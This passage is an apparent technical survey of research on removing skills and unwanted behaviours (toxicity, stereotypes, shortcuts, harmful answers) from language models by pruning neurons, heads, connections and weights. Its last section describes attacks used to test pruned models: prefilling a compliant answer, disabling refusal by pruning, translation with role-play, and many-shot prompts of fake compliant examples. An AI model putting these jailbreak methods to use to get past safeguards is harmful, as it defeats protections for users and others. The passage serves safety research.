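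The method was also less specific than the control task suggests. In an appendix, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested the five smaller models on other subjects after the same "CEO" cut. Accuracy fell by about 10% on capitals but by about 50% on companies' stock-market symbols. When they made the cut by searching for the symbols instead, accuracy on chief executives fell by about 70%. Film directors and book authors were similarly linked. The cut therefore seems to remove a region of related knowledge, and capitals happened to lie outside it.

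It is also unclear whether the deletions removed the names. A key that resembles "CEO" is likely to respond to that word in the question. Deleting many such keys could stop a model from recognising what the question is about, even if it still associates each company with the right person. Asking who runs a company, without using the word "CEO", would help distinguish these explanations.

### The same search for toxic language

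Because a behaviour is different from a stored fact, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also tried to make models less toxic. They averaged the embeddings of 24 common offensive tokens and searched for the weight vectors nearest to that average. They then gave the altered models 600 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier scored each response on six kinds of toxicity, and a response counted as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5.

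Removing 1% of the value vectors reduced toxicity by more than 35%, while removing random ones left it unchanged. Removing key vectors had no significant effect, although it had worked well when the target was chief executives. A plausible reason is that value vectors produce the offensive words, while keys respond to words in the prompt, and a prompt can provoke toxic text without containing any offensive words.

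The side effects were measured using perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the 1.3-billion-weight models, the cut raised perplexity on the toxic prompts from 31.81 to 49.03 and on Wikipedia from 11.19 to 15.07. The models got noticeably worse at predicting both kinds of text, especially the toxic prompts.

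In OPT-6.7B, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 8.62 to 64.12. The model had lost much of its command of written English, so its text may be less toxic simply because it is less coherent. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues consider two explanations: larger models may spread broad concepts over more neurons, or averaging a list of words may be a poor way to represent toxicity in a larger model. OPT-6.7B had given the best result on chief executives, so success with a topic does not carry over to a habit such as toxicity, even in the same model.

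### Why a habit is harder to find than a topic

"CEO" is a single token with its own vector, and questions about chief executives nearly always involve the concept it represents. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues observed that the search seemed to work better when the query token was more specific. Most unwanted behaviours have no such token. Searching with the embedding of "sycophancy" would find neurons that deal with the subject of flattery, which a model needs to discuss flattery at all. A sycophantic answer may contain "you're right", but so may an honest answer to a user who is right, and no single vector in the vocabulary represents the difference.

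Toxicity should be comparatively easy to find because it has a characteristic vocabulary. But most of the value vectors the search selected were in early layers, which researchers associate with shallow patterns in text, so the search may have found offensive words more than a tendency to be hostile. A query made of swear words also gives no obvious way to find what produces sentences that are polite but cruel.

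### Neurons with a gate

The method does not directly fit the MLPs in Llama and many other recent models. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues left Llama out for this reason. In these gated MLPs, each neuron has two input vectors, a gate $g$ and a second vector $u$, and it writes

$$\sigma(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\, v.$$

The neuron is strongly active only if both products are large, so similarity between a query and one of the input vectors is a weaker guide to when the neuron matters. The second product can also be negative. If $v$ points towards insults, $\sigma(g \cdot x)$ is 1 and $u \cdot x$ is −2, the neuron writes $-2v$ and makes insults less likely. A search of the value vectors would select this neuron for removal, but removing it would make insults more likely on that input. This hardly matters in the older type of MLP, because $\sigma$ never goes far below zero.

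*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that reads gated neurons one vector at a time and also handles neurons that serve several purposes. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. If a vector raises 10 tokens out of 10,000 by the same amount and leaves the rest alone, its token scores have a kurtosis of about 1,000, compared with 3 for scores that follow a bell curve. Neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept tended to have high kurtosis, with the median at the 90th percentile of comparable neurons in one model and the 95th in another.

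ROTATE uses an optimiser to rotate a weight vector towards a direction whose token scores have higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The tokens that stand out in the result might all concern, say, cooking. ROTATE then hides those tokens and repeats the search, so that the next direction has to involve other words. After 50 rounds, the directions together closely reproduce the original vector. The optimiser uses gradients, but it changes only the search direction and never runs the model, so the method involves no retraining.

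Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their search for directions was not guided by data, but they used example texts to write a description of each direction. A language model then wrote some sentences that fitted the description and others that did not. For 71% and 58% of the descriptions in the two Llama layers, the fitting sentences activated the neuron more strongly than the others, compared with 46% and 47% in Gemma. Descriptions from sparse autoencoders, which need large amounts of activation data, passed this test between 33% and 49% of the time, and random descriptions passed at most 25% of the time.

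They also removed single directions from a neuron. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the edited weight vector is

$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\,v.$$

Removing a direction from the neuron's gate nearly stopped the neuron from responding to texts that matched that direction, while it responded to other texts much as before. Removing a direction from the value vector made the words associated with that direction 87% to 90% rarer in the model's descriptions of the vector, and words associated with other directions became somewhat more common.

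This could help with neurons that support both an unwanted behaviour and a useful one, since one could remove part of a neuron and keep the rest. However, this method edits weights rather than pruning them, and the tests covered only single neurons. They don't show that removing a direction from every neuron that contains it would remove the matching behaviour from the model.

### Reading attention heads

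The best static results on removal come from attention heads. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, studied six models with up to 70 billion weights. Their method uses the matrix $W$ that turns what a head reads from a token into what it writes. Multiplying it by the input embeddings $E$ on one side and the output embeddings $U$ on the other gives a table

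$$M = E\,W\,U$$

with one row and one column for every token. If a head supplies the capitals of countries, "Paris" should be among the highest scores in the row for "France".

To find such heads, they listed pairs of words for 20 relations, such as a country and its capital or a word and its opposite. They counted a head as implementing a relation if the second word was among the top-scoring words, usually the top 10 or 25, for at least 15% of the pairs. The researcher still has to think of the relation and supply the pairs, but can look them up in the table without running the model.

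In one model, removing the heads with the highest scores for capitals reduced accuracy on that task from 0.97 to zero, while accuracy on control tasks went from 0.89 to 0.90. Removing random heads instead left accuracy on capitals at 0.95. Other relations were harder to isolate. Removing the heads that copy words reduced copying accuracy only from 1.00 to 0.68. Removing those that turn "big" into "bigger" reduced accuracy on that task from 0.91 to 0.20, but also reduced accuracy on its control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. Elhelo and Geva found that smaller models tend to encode more relations in one head, which would make it harder to remove one relation without affecting others.

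The table doesn't show when a head attends to a given token. In Llama-3.1-8B, when each head attended only to the word in question, the static scores had correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 with the heads' actual outputs for most relations. With normal attention to the surrounding text, the correlations for some relations were much weaker. For example, the correlation for the relation between a word and its last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

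Context limits other readings of weights in the same way. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method that works on transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to imitate an MLP. WeightLens finds unusually large virtual weights between features in different layers, traces these connections back to tokens and uses the tokens to describe the features.

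Many such connections were noise or held only in certain contexts, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran the model on each candidate token and kept only the tokens that activated the feature. For features that respond to particular words, the descriptions were at least as good as those from methods that rely on large datasets. The researchers concluded that weights alone are not enough for features that depend on context, and they built a second method that runs the model on text.

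### Whether a single weight has a describable role

Weights can be hard to read because the method is poor or because they have no simple role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined the second possibility in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight at a time to zero and ran the model on a body of text to see which predictions changed, so their method does require running the model. A language model then proposed up to 100 short computer programs that might identify where the predictions changed, such as one that checks whether the current word is *import* or *from*.

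They tested each program by removing the weight, then restoring it either only where the program applied or only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the program applies cuts that increase to 0.0001, the program accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else still leaves an increase of 0.00095, those other places account for 5%, which leaves 95%. The program's score is the lower of the two figures, 90%. A weight passed if its best program scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half of the text.

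Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared ordinary dense models with sparse ones, in which training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero. The table shows what percentage of the non-zero weights passed on the text the program was based on, and what percentage passed reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Original text | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
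| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 0.4 |

For the dense models, nearly all the descriptions of weights that seemed to work on the original text failed on new text. Someone who labels weights without checking the labels on new text could easily think they understand a model when they don't. In the sparse code model, the weights were often surprisingly specific. One neuron responded to numbers in general, and its nine non-zero input weights had distinct roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

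The models were small, and the programs could only examine nearby tokens. A weight that responds to the tone of a conversation would therefore fail the test even if it had a clear role. The low rates for dense models don't rule out pruning by attribution score, but they make it unlikely that someone could identify the weights that produce flattery by inspecting an ordinary model one weight at a time.

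### From single parts to whole paths

Removing a behaviour usually involves a chain of parts across several layers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, which appeared at the AAAI conference, tried to isolate such chains in GPT-2 small. The difficulty is that an MLP's response to two inputs together differs from the sum of its responses to each. With a function that turns negative numbers into zero, 3 and −2 give 1 together, but separately they give 3 and 0. Chen and colleagues add a compensation term for the difference, which is −2 in this example:

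$$\mathrm{mlp}(a + x) = \mathrm{mlp}(a) + \mathrm{mlp}(x) + \mathrm{Cps}(x),$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention heads, which itself depends on $x$. They can then write each layer as an exact sum of 29 components and follow separate chains from layer to layer.

This algebra holds for every input, but the compensation term and the attention patterns change with the text, so the weights alone aren't enough to identify which chains matter. To find those, Chen and colleagues used more than 10,000 text samples. They made two altered versions of each sample, one to capture what the model predicts from the last token alone and one to capture the effect of other skills. They then ran a standard circuit-finding method on all three versions and kept as skill paths only those that appeared for the original text and neither altered version.

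Removing the 325 to 622 paths for a skill changed the model's prediction on almost every test sample, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. The paths for more complex skills also contained those for simpler ones. For example, continuing a repeated sequence builds on carrying information forward from the previous token. Cutting the whole path for the complex skill would damage the simple one too, so a practitioner would have to find the part that only the complex skill uses. Even then, different paths pass through the same components, so no path has its own separate set of weights to delete.

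## Experiments that remove skills and habits by pruning neurons, heads and connections

Researchers can find what to prune by running a model on texts that show a behaviour, rather than looking for a word that stands for it. They collect a target set of these texts and a preservation set of texts that show abilities to keep, then remove the parts of the network that matter more for the target set. The first experiments described here, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now obsolete. Later work has found better ways to score the parts and moved to newer models, but the early results clearly show the basic trade-off between removing a behaviour and preserving other abilities.

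### Scoring neurons by their activity

The simplest method is selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots introduced in *Dissecting Language Models* (2024). It relies on the observation that most neurons stay close to zero on most inputs. A neuron's average distance from zero on a set of texts is therefore a rough measure of how much it contributes there. For a neuron $n$ with value $z_n(d)$ at token $d$ of a dataset $D$, this importance is

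$$I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|.$$

The neuron's score is the ratio of its importance on the two sets,

$$\mathrm{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{target}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{preserve}}, n) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on other text, while another averages 2.0 and 1.6. Their scores are about 6 and 1.25, so the method removes the 0.6 neuron. The other is more active on code, but removing it would damage everything else almost as much.

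To remove coding ability, Pochinkov and Schoots recorded 100,000 next-token predictions on code and on the Pile, a general text collection from which they had filtered most of the code. They deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, ran the pruned model on the texts again to get new scores that allowed for self-repair, and repeated this until no neurons were left. A practitioner would stop much earlier, once the model's performance on general text had suffered too much. The method computes no gradients, and all the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

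The largest OPT model Pochinkov and Schoots tested, with 6.7 billion weights, had lost about 35% of its accuracy on code by the time it had lost 5% on general text. When it had lost 80% on code, it had lost 20% on general text. When its perplexity on code had risen by a factor of 64, its perplexity on general text had doubled. The pruning was clearly selective, but a model with double the perplexity is badly damaged. At the more acceptable loss of 5% on general text, the model kept most of its accuracy on code. Predicting the next token of a program is also different from writing a program that works. Pochinkov and Schoots could not tell whether they had removed knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text formatted as code.

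### How far skills can be separated

One can reduce the whole trade-off to a single number. Plot accuracy on code against accuracy on general text as pruning proceeds, each as a fraction of its original value, with code on the vertical axis. If coding disappears before anything else suffers, the curve drops straight down and the area $A$ under it is 0. If both abilities decline at the same rate, the curve is a diagonal and $A$ is ½. Separability is then

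$$|1 - 2A|,$$

which is 0% for the diagonal and 100% for a perfect separation. Early experiments with this measure gave about 65–75% for code against general text in the larger OPT and Galactica models, and 45–65% in smaller ones. Python was much harder to separate from other programming languages, at 20–35% in larger models and between 0 and 20% in smaller ones.

Separability is an area measured over the whole pruning process, down to an empty model, so it includes stages where the model is already useless. The early figures also don't subtract the score that random pruning would get. A separability of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of a skill can be removed without other damage.

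The type of unit pruned matters a great deal. Pochinkov and Schoots compared MLP neurons with attention neurons, which are the individual values that a head computes before writing to the residual stream. The table shows the largest gap they found, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

| Model | Pruning MLP neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
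| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Removing whole heads worked worst, with gaps of only 15 to 19 points on a different accuracy measure, compared with 39 to 66 for MLP neurons. Pythia is the exception in the table, and its developers trained it without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although they had expected the opposite. These model families differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't settle whether it does.

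More recent results also favour neurons. Li and Subramani compared ablating a task's own circuit with ablating other tasks' circuits. The difference was tiny for heads and MLP blocks, but for neurons it was 29.4 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.1 with mean ablation, using the same scoring method.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a broader test, with 46 tasks and six models. The researchers ranked neurons by attribution score, then switched off high-ranking ones. Switching off neurons selected for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The affected models made grammatical mistakes but could still reason. When neurons for physical reasoning were switched off instead, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Language was the most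 selective domain, so these figures are the best case. Switching neurons off is also important as a direct test of the attribution scores, because researchers rarely check whether such scores identify causally important neurons, according to Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) in *Faithfulness to Refusal*.

Very narrow behaviours may depend on just a few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of nine neurons, each in a different layer, that helps a model choose between "there is" and "there are". Another group, of seven neurons, copies text from earlier in the prompt. To see which neurons mattered most, the researchers kept every possible subset of each group in turn. However, they used 100 prompts for which they already knew the group was necessary and sufficient, so the behaviour may depend on other neurons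 in other prompts. Grammatical agreement is also a much simpler target than a habit such as flattery.

### Pruning against toxic text

Pochinkov and Schoots also applied their method to toxicity, using comments labelled toxic as the target set and civil ones as the preservation set. They removed 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large and had it continue the same prompt 1,000 times. The share of toxic continuations fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.0 to 18.5. An earlier method based on fine-tuning had reduced the share from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same increase in perplexity, so pruning did about as well.

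Removing 0.5% of both MLP and attention neurons from Llama-2-7B reduced toxic continuations from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. However, the initial rate of 1.5% left little room for improvement, and each model was tested on only one prompt. The test doesn't measure how the pruned models would respond to someone trying to provoke toxic output.

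There was also little room to prune further. After a second cut of the same size, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell to zero and its perplexity exceeded 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots think the second cut included a few critical MLP neurons, possibly ones with very large values that affect how the model rescales its residual stream. No output was toxic enough to count, but average toxicity rose because the text was garbled. Judged only by the share of toxic outputs, the second cut would have seemed as successful as the first.

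### Cutting connections instead of neurons

A neuron or head often serves several purposes, so removing it affects all of them. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried to avoid this by cutting individual connections. They treated GPT-2 small as a graph of 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output). Each node can receive the output of every earlier one through the residual stream, which gives the graph 11,611 connections.

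Each connection has an adjustable switch $w$ between 0 and 1. If the sending component outputs $v$, the receiving component gets

$$w\,v + (1 - w)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is either zero or the sender's average output. All switches start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. An optimiser then adjusts them to minimise

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha L_{\text{toxic}} + \lambda R.$$

The first two terms are the model's loss on web text and on toxic posts from the forum 4chan. Subtracting the second loss pushes the optimisation towards making toxic text less likely, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The term $R$ penalises cuts, so that few remain at the end, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Finally, Li and colleagues rounded every switch to 0 or 1.

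This is a learned mask, which uses more optimisation than selective pruning but never changes the model's weights. It has about 11,600 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 100 million in full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because full fine-tuning could simply memorise a small set of toxic examples.

They found one mask that cut 12 connections, replacing their values with zero, and another that cut 84, replacing their values with averages. In the table, toxicity is an automatic score between 0 and 1 for the model's continuations of toxic prompts. The "worst prompts" are those that the original model continued with highly toxic text.

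| Version | Toxicity | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting about 0.1% of the connections reduced toxicity by more than a quarter and had almost no effect on ordinary text. Fine-tuning on the same two losses nearly eliminated toxicity, but the fine-tuned model became much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed something toxic. Such a model might fail to respond sensibly to an abusive user.

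However, Li and colleagues had defined removing a behaviour as giving the model a high loss on examples of it. The loss on toxic text hardly changed, and with 84 connections cut it was slightly lower than before. The model wrote less toxic text but could predict such text as well as before, so the cuts seem to have changed what the model tends to write more than what it has learned.

Neither mask can be saved in the weight file, so anyone who runs the weights without the masking code gets the original behaviour. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by pruning individual weights, which reduced sycophancy in models about sixty times larger than GPT-2 small.

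### Neurons for stereotypes

A stereotype is a bit like a stored fact because it links a group to an attribute, so methods that locate facts are a natural way to look for stereotypes. *The Devil is in the Neurons* presents an early method of this kind, which finds neurons that contribute to social bias and sets their activations to zero whenever the model runs.

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, tested the idea on a larger set of stereotypes. They used BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks instead of writing text. From an existing collection of biased sentences they extracted 1,018 stereotypes, such as "young people lack a work ethic", and wrote ten sentences for each with the group left blank. They scored neurons with integrated gradients, which adds up a neuron's effect as its value rises from zero to its actual level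 $z$:

$$\mathrm{score} = z \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p(\alpha z)}{\partial z}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the stereotyped group. A single gradient can be near zero if a neuron's effect has already levelled off. Summing the gradients at steps leading up to that point avoids this problem.

On average, the method selected only one to three neurons per stereotype. Voria and colleagues then switched off the neurons for each category of bias and measured perplexity on the missing word, which rises as the model becomes less sure of the stereotyped answer. In one version of BERT, perplexity rose by 93% on the targeted category and by 30% on control sentences. In the version with the largest effect, it rose by 134% and 103%, so the intervention was much less selective. The control sentences were stereotypes from other categories, so they don't measure damage to ordinary language. Performance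 suffered little on several software-engineering tasks, such as detecting rude comments. But lower confidence in a stereotype doesn't show that the model has become fair, because it could now favour a different group just as strongly.

Results in models that write text have been less encouraging. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The old neighbor knocked on the door" and "The young neighbor knocked on the door". They scored each neuron by how much its average activation changed between the two prompts:

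$$\mathrm{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left|\, \bar a^{(1)}_p - \bar a^{(2)}_p \,\right|,$$

where $P$ is the set of pairs and $\bar a$ is the average activation over a prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, they set at most 40 neurons to zero, or about 0.03% of those in the MLPs. The model kept 99.49% of its performance on reasoning and general knowledge, but its bias sometimes went up instead of down.

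This happens because the score uses the absolute difference between a neuron's average activations. If one neuron averages 0.8 for "old" and 0.3 for "young", and another averages 0.3 and 0.8, both score 0.5, even though one may promote a stereotype while the other counteracts it. Martra and colleagues conclude that the score needs a sign. They also take the small loss in performance as evidence that demographic bias and general abilities use separate circuits. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, since 40 neurons could be unnecessary for a benchmark without containing the source of the bias.

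Even a signed score can't separate functions that share neurons. *GKnow* (2026) examines whether the neurons behind gender stereotypes also handle factual gender, such as the fact that "mother" refers to a woman. Ablating the highest-scoring neurons made personal pronouns in general less likely. Ablating only the neurons linked exclusively to stereotypes had too weak an effect to change the model's final predictions.

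Finding where a model represents a stereotype also does not guarantee finding what makes it use one. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier, to detect stereotypes from a model's activations. The probe was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. Removing around 5% of neurons reduced its accuracy to chance, as did removing about 20% of attention heads. However, zeroing the top-ranked neurons hardly changed the models' own preference for stereotyped sentences. The probe may have relied on information that the models don't need when generating text.

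Some neurons that respond to bias may be useful. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) proposes finding neurons that help a model recognise bias and strengthening them by multiplying their activations by a constant. If such neurons help prevent biased answers, deleting everything associated with bias will remove some of the model's protection against it.

Pruning a model to compress it can also create bias. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, a 2026 study, tracked questions to which the full models had never given a stereotyped answer. After a standard compression method zeroed half of the weights, Mistral-7B at least sometimes gave stereotyped answers to 41% of these questions, Phi-3.5-mini to 8% and Gemma-2-9B to 1%. With 10% of the weights removed, the figure was about 1% or less for all three. Targeted cuts are usually far smaller than that, but practitioners should still check for new biases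 as well as the one they are removing.

### Neurons for shortcuts

A model can also answer questions using superficial patterns, such as a keyword that often accompanies a particular answer. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the neurons behind such shortcuts. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to a model's preferred answer, correct or not. They then tried removing between 5% and 40% of the top-ranked neurons in one layer at a time, and kept the most accurate version.

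The method needed only ten examples and scored all the neurons in less than a minute. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 75.2% to 82.4%, and on MMLU from 63.5% to 66.8%. Two other recent models also improved on all six tasks, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. The method is gradient-scored pruning followed by a search. Ali and colleagues call it fine-tuning, although it doesn't change the remaining weights. Only the search step needs the correct answers.

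For a model with 32 layers, the search compares 256 options on only ten examples, so many options must tie. Still, the consistent gains on separate test questions suggest that the chosen pruning has a real effect. It is less clear that the removed neurons were responsible for shortcuts. Ali and colleagues infer this from the improvement in accuracy, but nobody examined what the neurons did. Full fine-tuning also works much better when enough data is available. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-2-7B scored 90.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 63.8% after pruning and 63.1% for the original model.

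Pruning can also help when a model copies an answer from the examples in its prompt instead of working out the task. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, found that removing the neurons responsible improved the model's internal representation of the task. This finding is a little more informative than an accuracy score because it suggests how those neurons interfered.

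### Reading the parts before removing them

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had people decide what to remove. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using a small language model's representations of their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting profession or gender. On balanced data, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

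Their method, SHIFT, first uses sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into features that are easier to interpret than neurons. It then uses attribution scores to find the few dozen features that most affect the classifier. A person reads texts that activate each feature and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. If the task is to identify someone's profession, a feature that responds to words such as "she" is irrelevant, so the person marks it for ablation.

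Without any retraining, these ablations raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered agreement with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier on the same skewed data, with the features still ablated, added a smaller gain, bringing accuracy on profession to 93.1%. This matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

Human judgement mattered here because the two cues appeared together in the data. When every professor is a man, a feature for maleness and a feature for academic work both help the classifier, so attribution scores alone cannot identify which one to remove. Selective pruning would have the same problem if every toxic comment in its target set happened to be about politics. It might remove political knowledge along with the toxic behaviour, and a test set with the same flaw would not reveal the mistake.

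An automatic score can choose features nearly as well as a person can if balanced data is available. When Marks and colleagues chose features this way, accuracy on profession was 88.5%, the same as with the human choice. Accuracy on the least accurately classified combination of profession and gender was lower, at 62.9% compared with 76.0% for the human choice. Choosing neurons instead of features, also with balanced data, gave only 75.5% on profession. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing features rather than neurons, and human understanding mainly made balanced data unnecessary.

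SHIFT would be harder to apply to flattery in a large chatbot. The experiment used a language model with only 70 million weights and a task with two possible answers. A broader behaviour could involve thousands of features, many with no obvious description, and a person can misjudge a feature from a few examples. The method also ablates features in the activations, so the autoencoders have to run whenever the model does. Recognising that a feature serves two purposes also doesn't separate them. Someone who understood why the neurons in *GKnow* affect both stereotypes and facts about gender would still have to choose between keeping both and damaging both.

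## Experiments that remove harmful responses by pruning single weights

Single weights are smaller targets than neurons or heads, and a model has billions of them, so there's a better chance of finding some that matter to an unwanted behaviour and to little else. In 2026, two groups pruned single weights to reduce harmful responses, meaning usable answers to requests for things like malware or hate speech. Orgad and colleagues scored weights with gradients and removed about 0.001% of them or less. Si, Li and colleagues, in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, used no gradients and removed up to about 3%. Both groups found large drops in harmful output, but only Orgad and colleagues tested whether a pruned model could still produce harmful output when it was unable to refuse.

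### Scoring and selecting the weights

Orgad and colleagues call their method Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning, or B-TAP. It needs examples of harmful answers, which a safety-trained model seldom gives, so they disabled refusal in a copy of each model and had the copy answer 512 harmful requests from a public collection. They put 412 of these answers in the target set and used the other 100 to choose settings. The preservation set contained 412 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, with good answers.

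Each weight $W$ then gets the attribution score from the sycophancy experiment, with its sign reversed:

$$I = W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a harmful answer. Suppose $W$ is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.4, so $I$ is −0.2. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, which changes the loss by about −0.5 × −0.4, or +0.2. The harmful answer becomes about 18% less likely. A negative score therefore indicates a weight that supports harmful answers. The numbers here are much larger than any real ones, because a single weight among billions usually has a tiny effect.

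If the gradient were +0.4 instead, the score would be +0.2, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. B-TAP never prunes such weights. For the preservation set, Orgad and colleagues used absolute values, as in the sycophancy experiment.

After averaging the scores over each set, they made two lists. One contained the fraction $q$ of weights that most support harmful answers, and the other contained the fraction $p$ that matter most to ordinary ones. They pruned the weights that were on the first list but not the second:

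$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{ordinary}}(p).$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $q$ was 0.004% and $p$ was 0.07%, which gives roughly 320,000 candidates for pruning and 5.6 million protected weights. Pruning removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. If that range holds for Llama, most of the weights that best support harmful answers were also important for ordinary ones, so the method did not prune them.

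Orgad and colleagues chose $p$ and $q$ by trying many combinations on the 100 reserved requests. Among the combinations that brought harmfulness below a set level, they kept the one with the best accuracy on trivia questions. Like Shapira and colleagues, they scored the weights once, on the original model, and removed the selected ones together. The scoring worked much better on plain text than on text with the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. They suspect that the markers led the scoring to pick out weights that process the chat format.

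### Testing a model that cannot refuse

A pruned model might stop giving harmful answers because it can no longer write them, or because it refuses more often. Orgad and colleagues used two types of attack to distinguish these explanations. In one, the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, which the model then continues. The other disables refusal by pruning the weights responsible for it. Their most demanding test combined both attacks. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT scored each response from 0 to 1 according to how willing and how specific it was, so a rambling answer with no useful content scored low.

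The table shows the largest percentage reduction in harmfulness that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 10 percentage points. In both columns, the attacker supplied the opening of the answer.

| Model | Refusal working | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 90.4 | 39.7 |
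| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, pruning worked about as well when the model couldn't refuse. Many of the pruned models' responses in this condition were incoherent or repeated the same few characters. Pruning had therefore damaged the ability to produce harmful answers. In Mistral and the first OLMo version, most of the improvement disappeared when the model couldn't refuse.

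These percentages are optimistic because each is the best of many settings, chosen on the same requests that produced the score. Orgad and colleagues also tested their chosen settings on 150 new requests. With refusal disabled and the opening supplied, pruning reduced Llama's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35. Under the same attack, the pruned Qwen-14B scored 0.13 and the pruned Qwen-32B scored 0.46, so only the 14B model came close to losing the behaviour.

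The choice of weights mattered. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect on harmfulness or anything else. Removing the next group down the harmfulness ranking reduced harmfulness less than removing the top group, particularly in the Qwen models and under the strongest attack.

Orgad and colleagues tried several other attacks that left refusal working. One translated the requests into other languages and added role-playing instructions. All three models scored between 0.15 and 0.34 before pruning and at most 0.002 afterwards. Another attack filled a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With 256 examples, the pruned Qwen models scored about 0.02 or less, but pruning only reduced Llama's score from 0.425 to 0.239. With 16 examples, the pruned Llama scored 0.245, slightly worse than its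 0.218 before pruning.

### One mechanism for different kinds of harm

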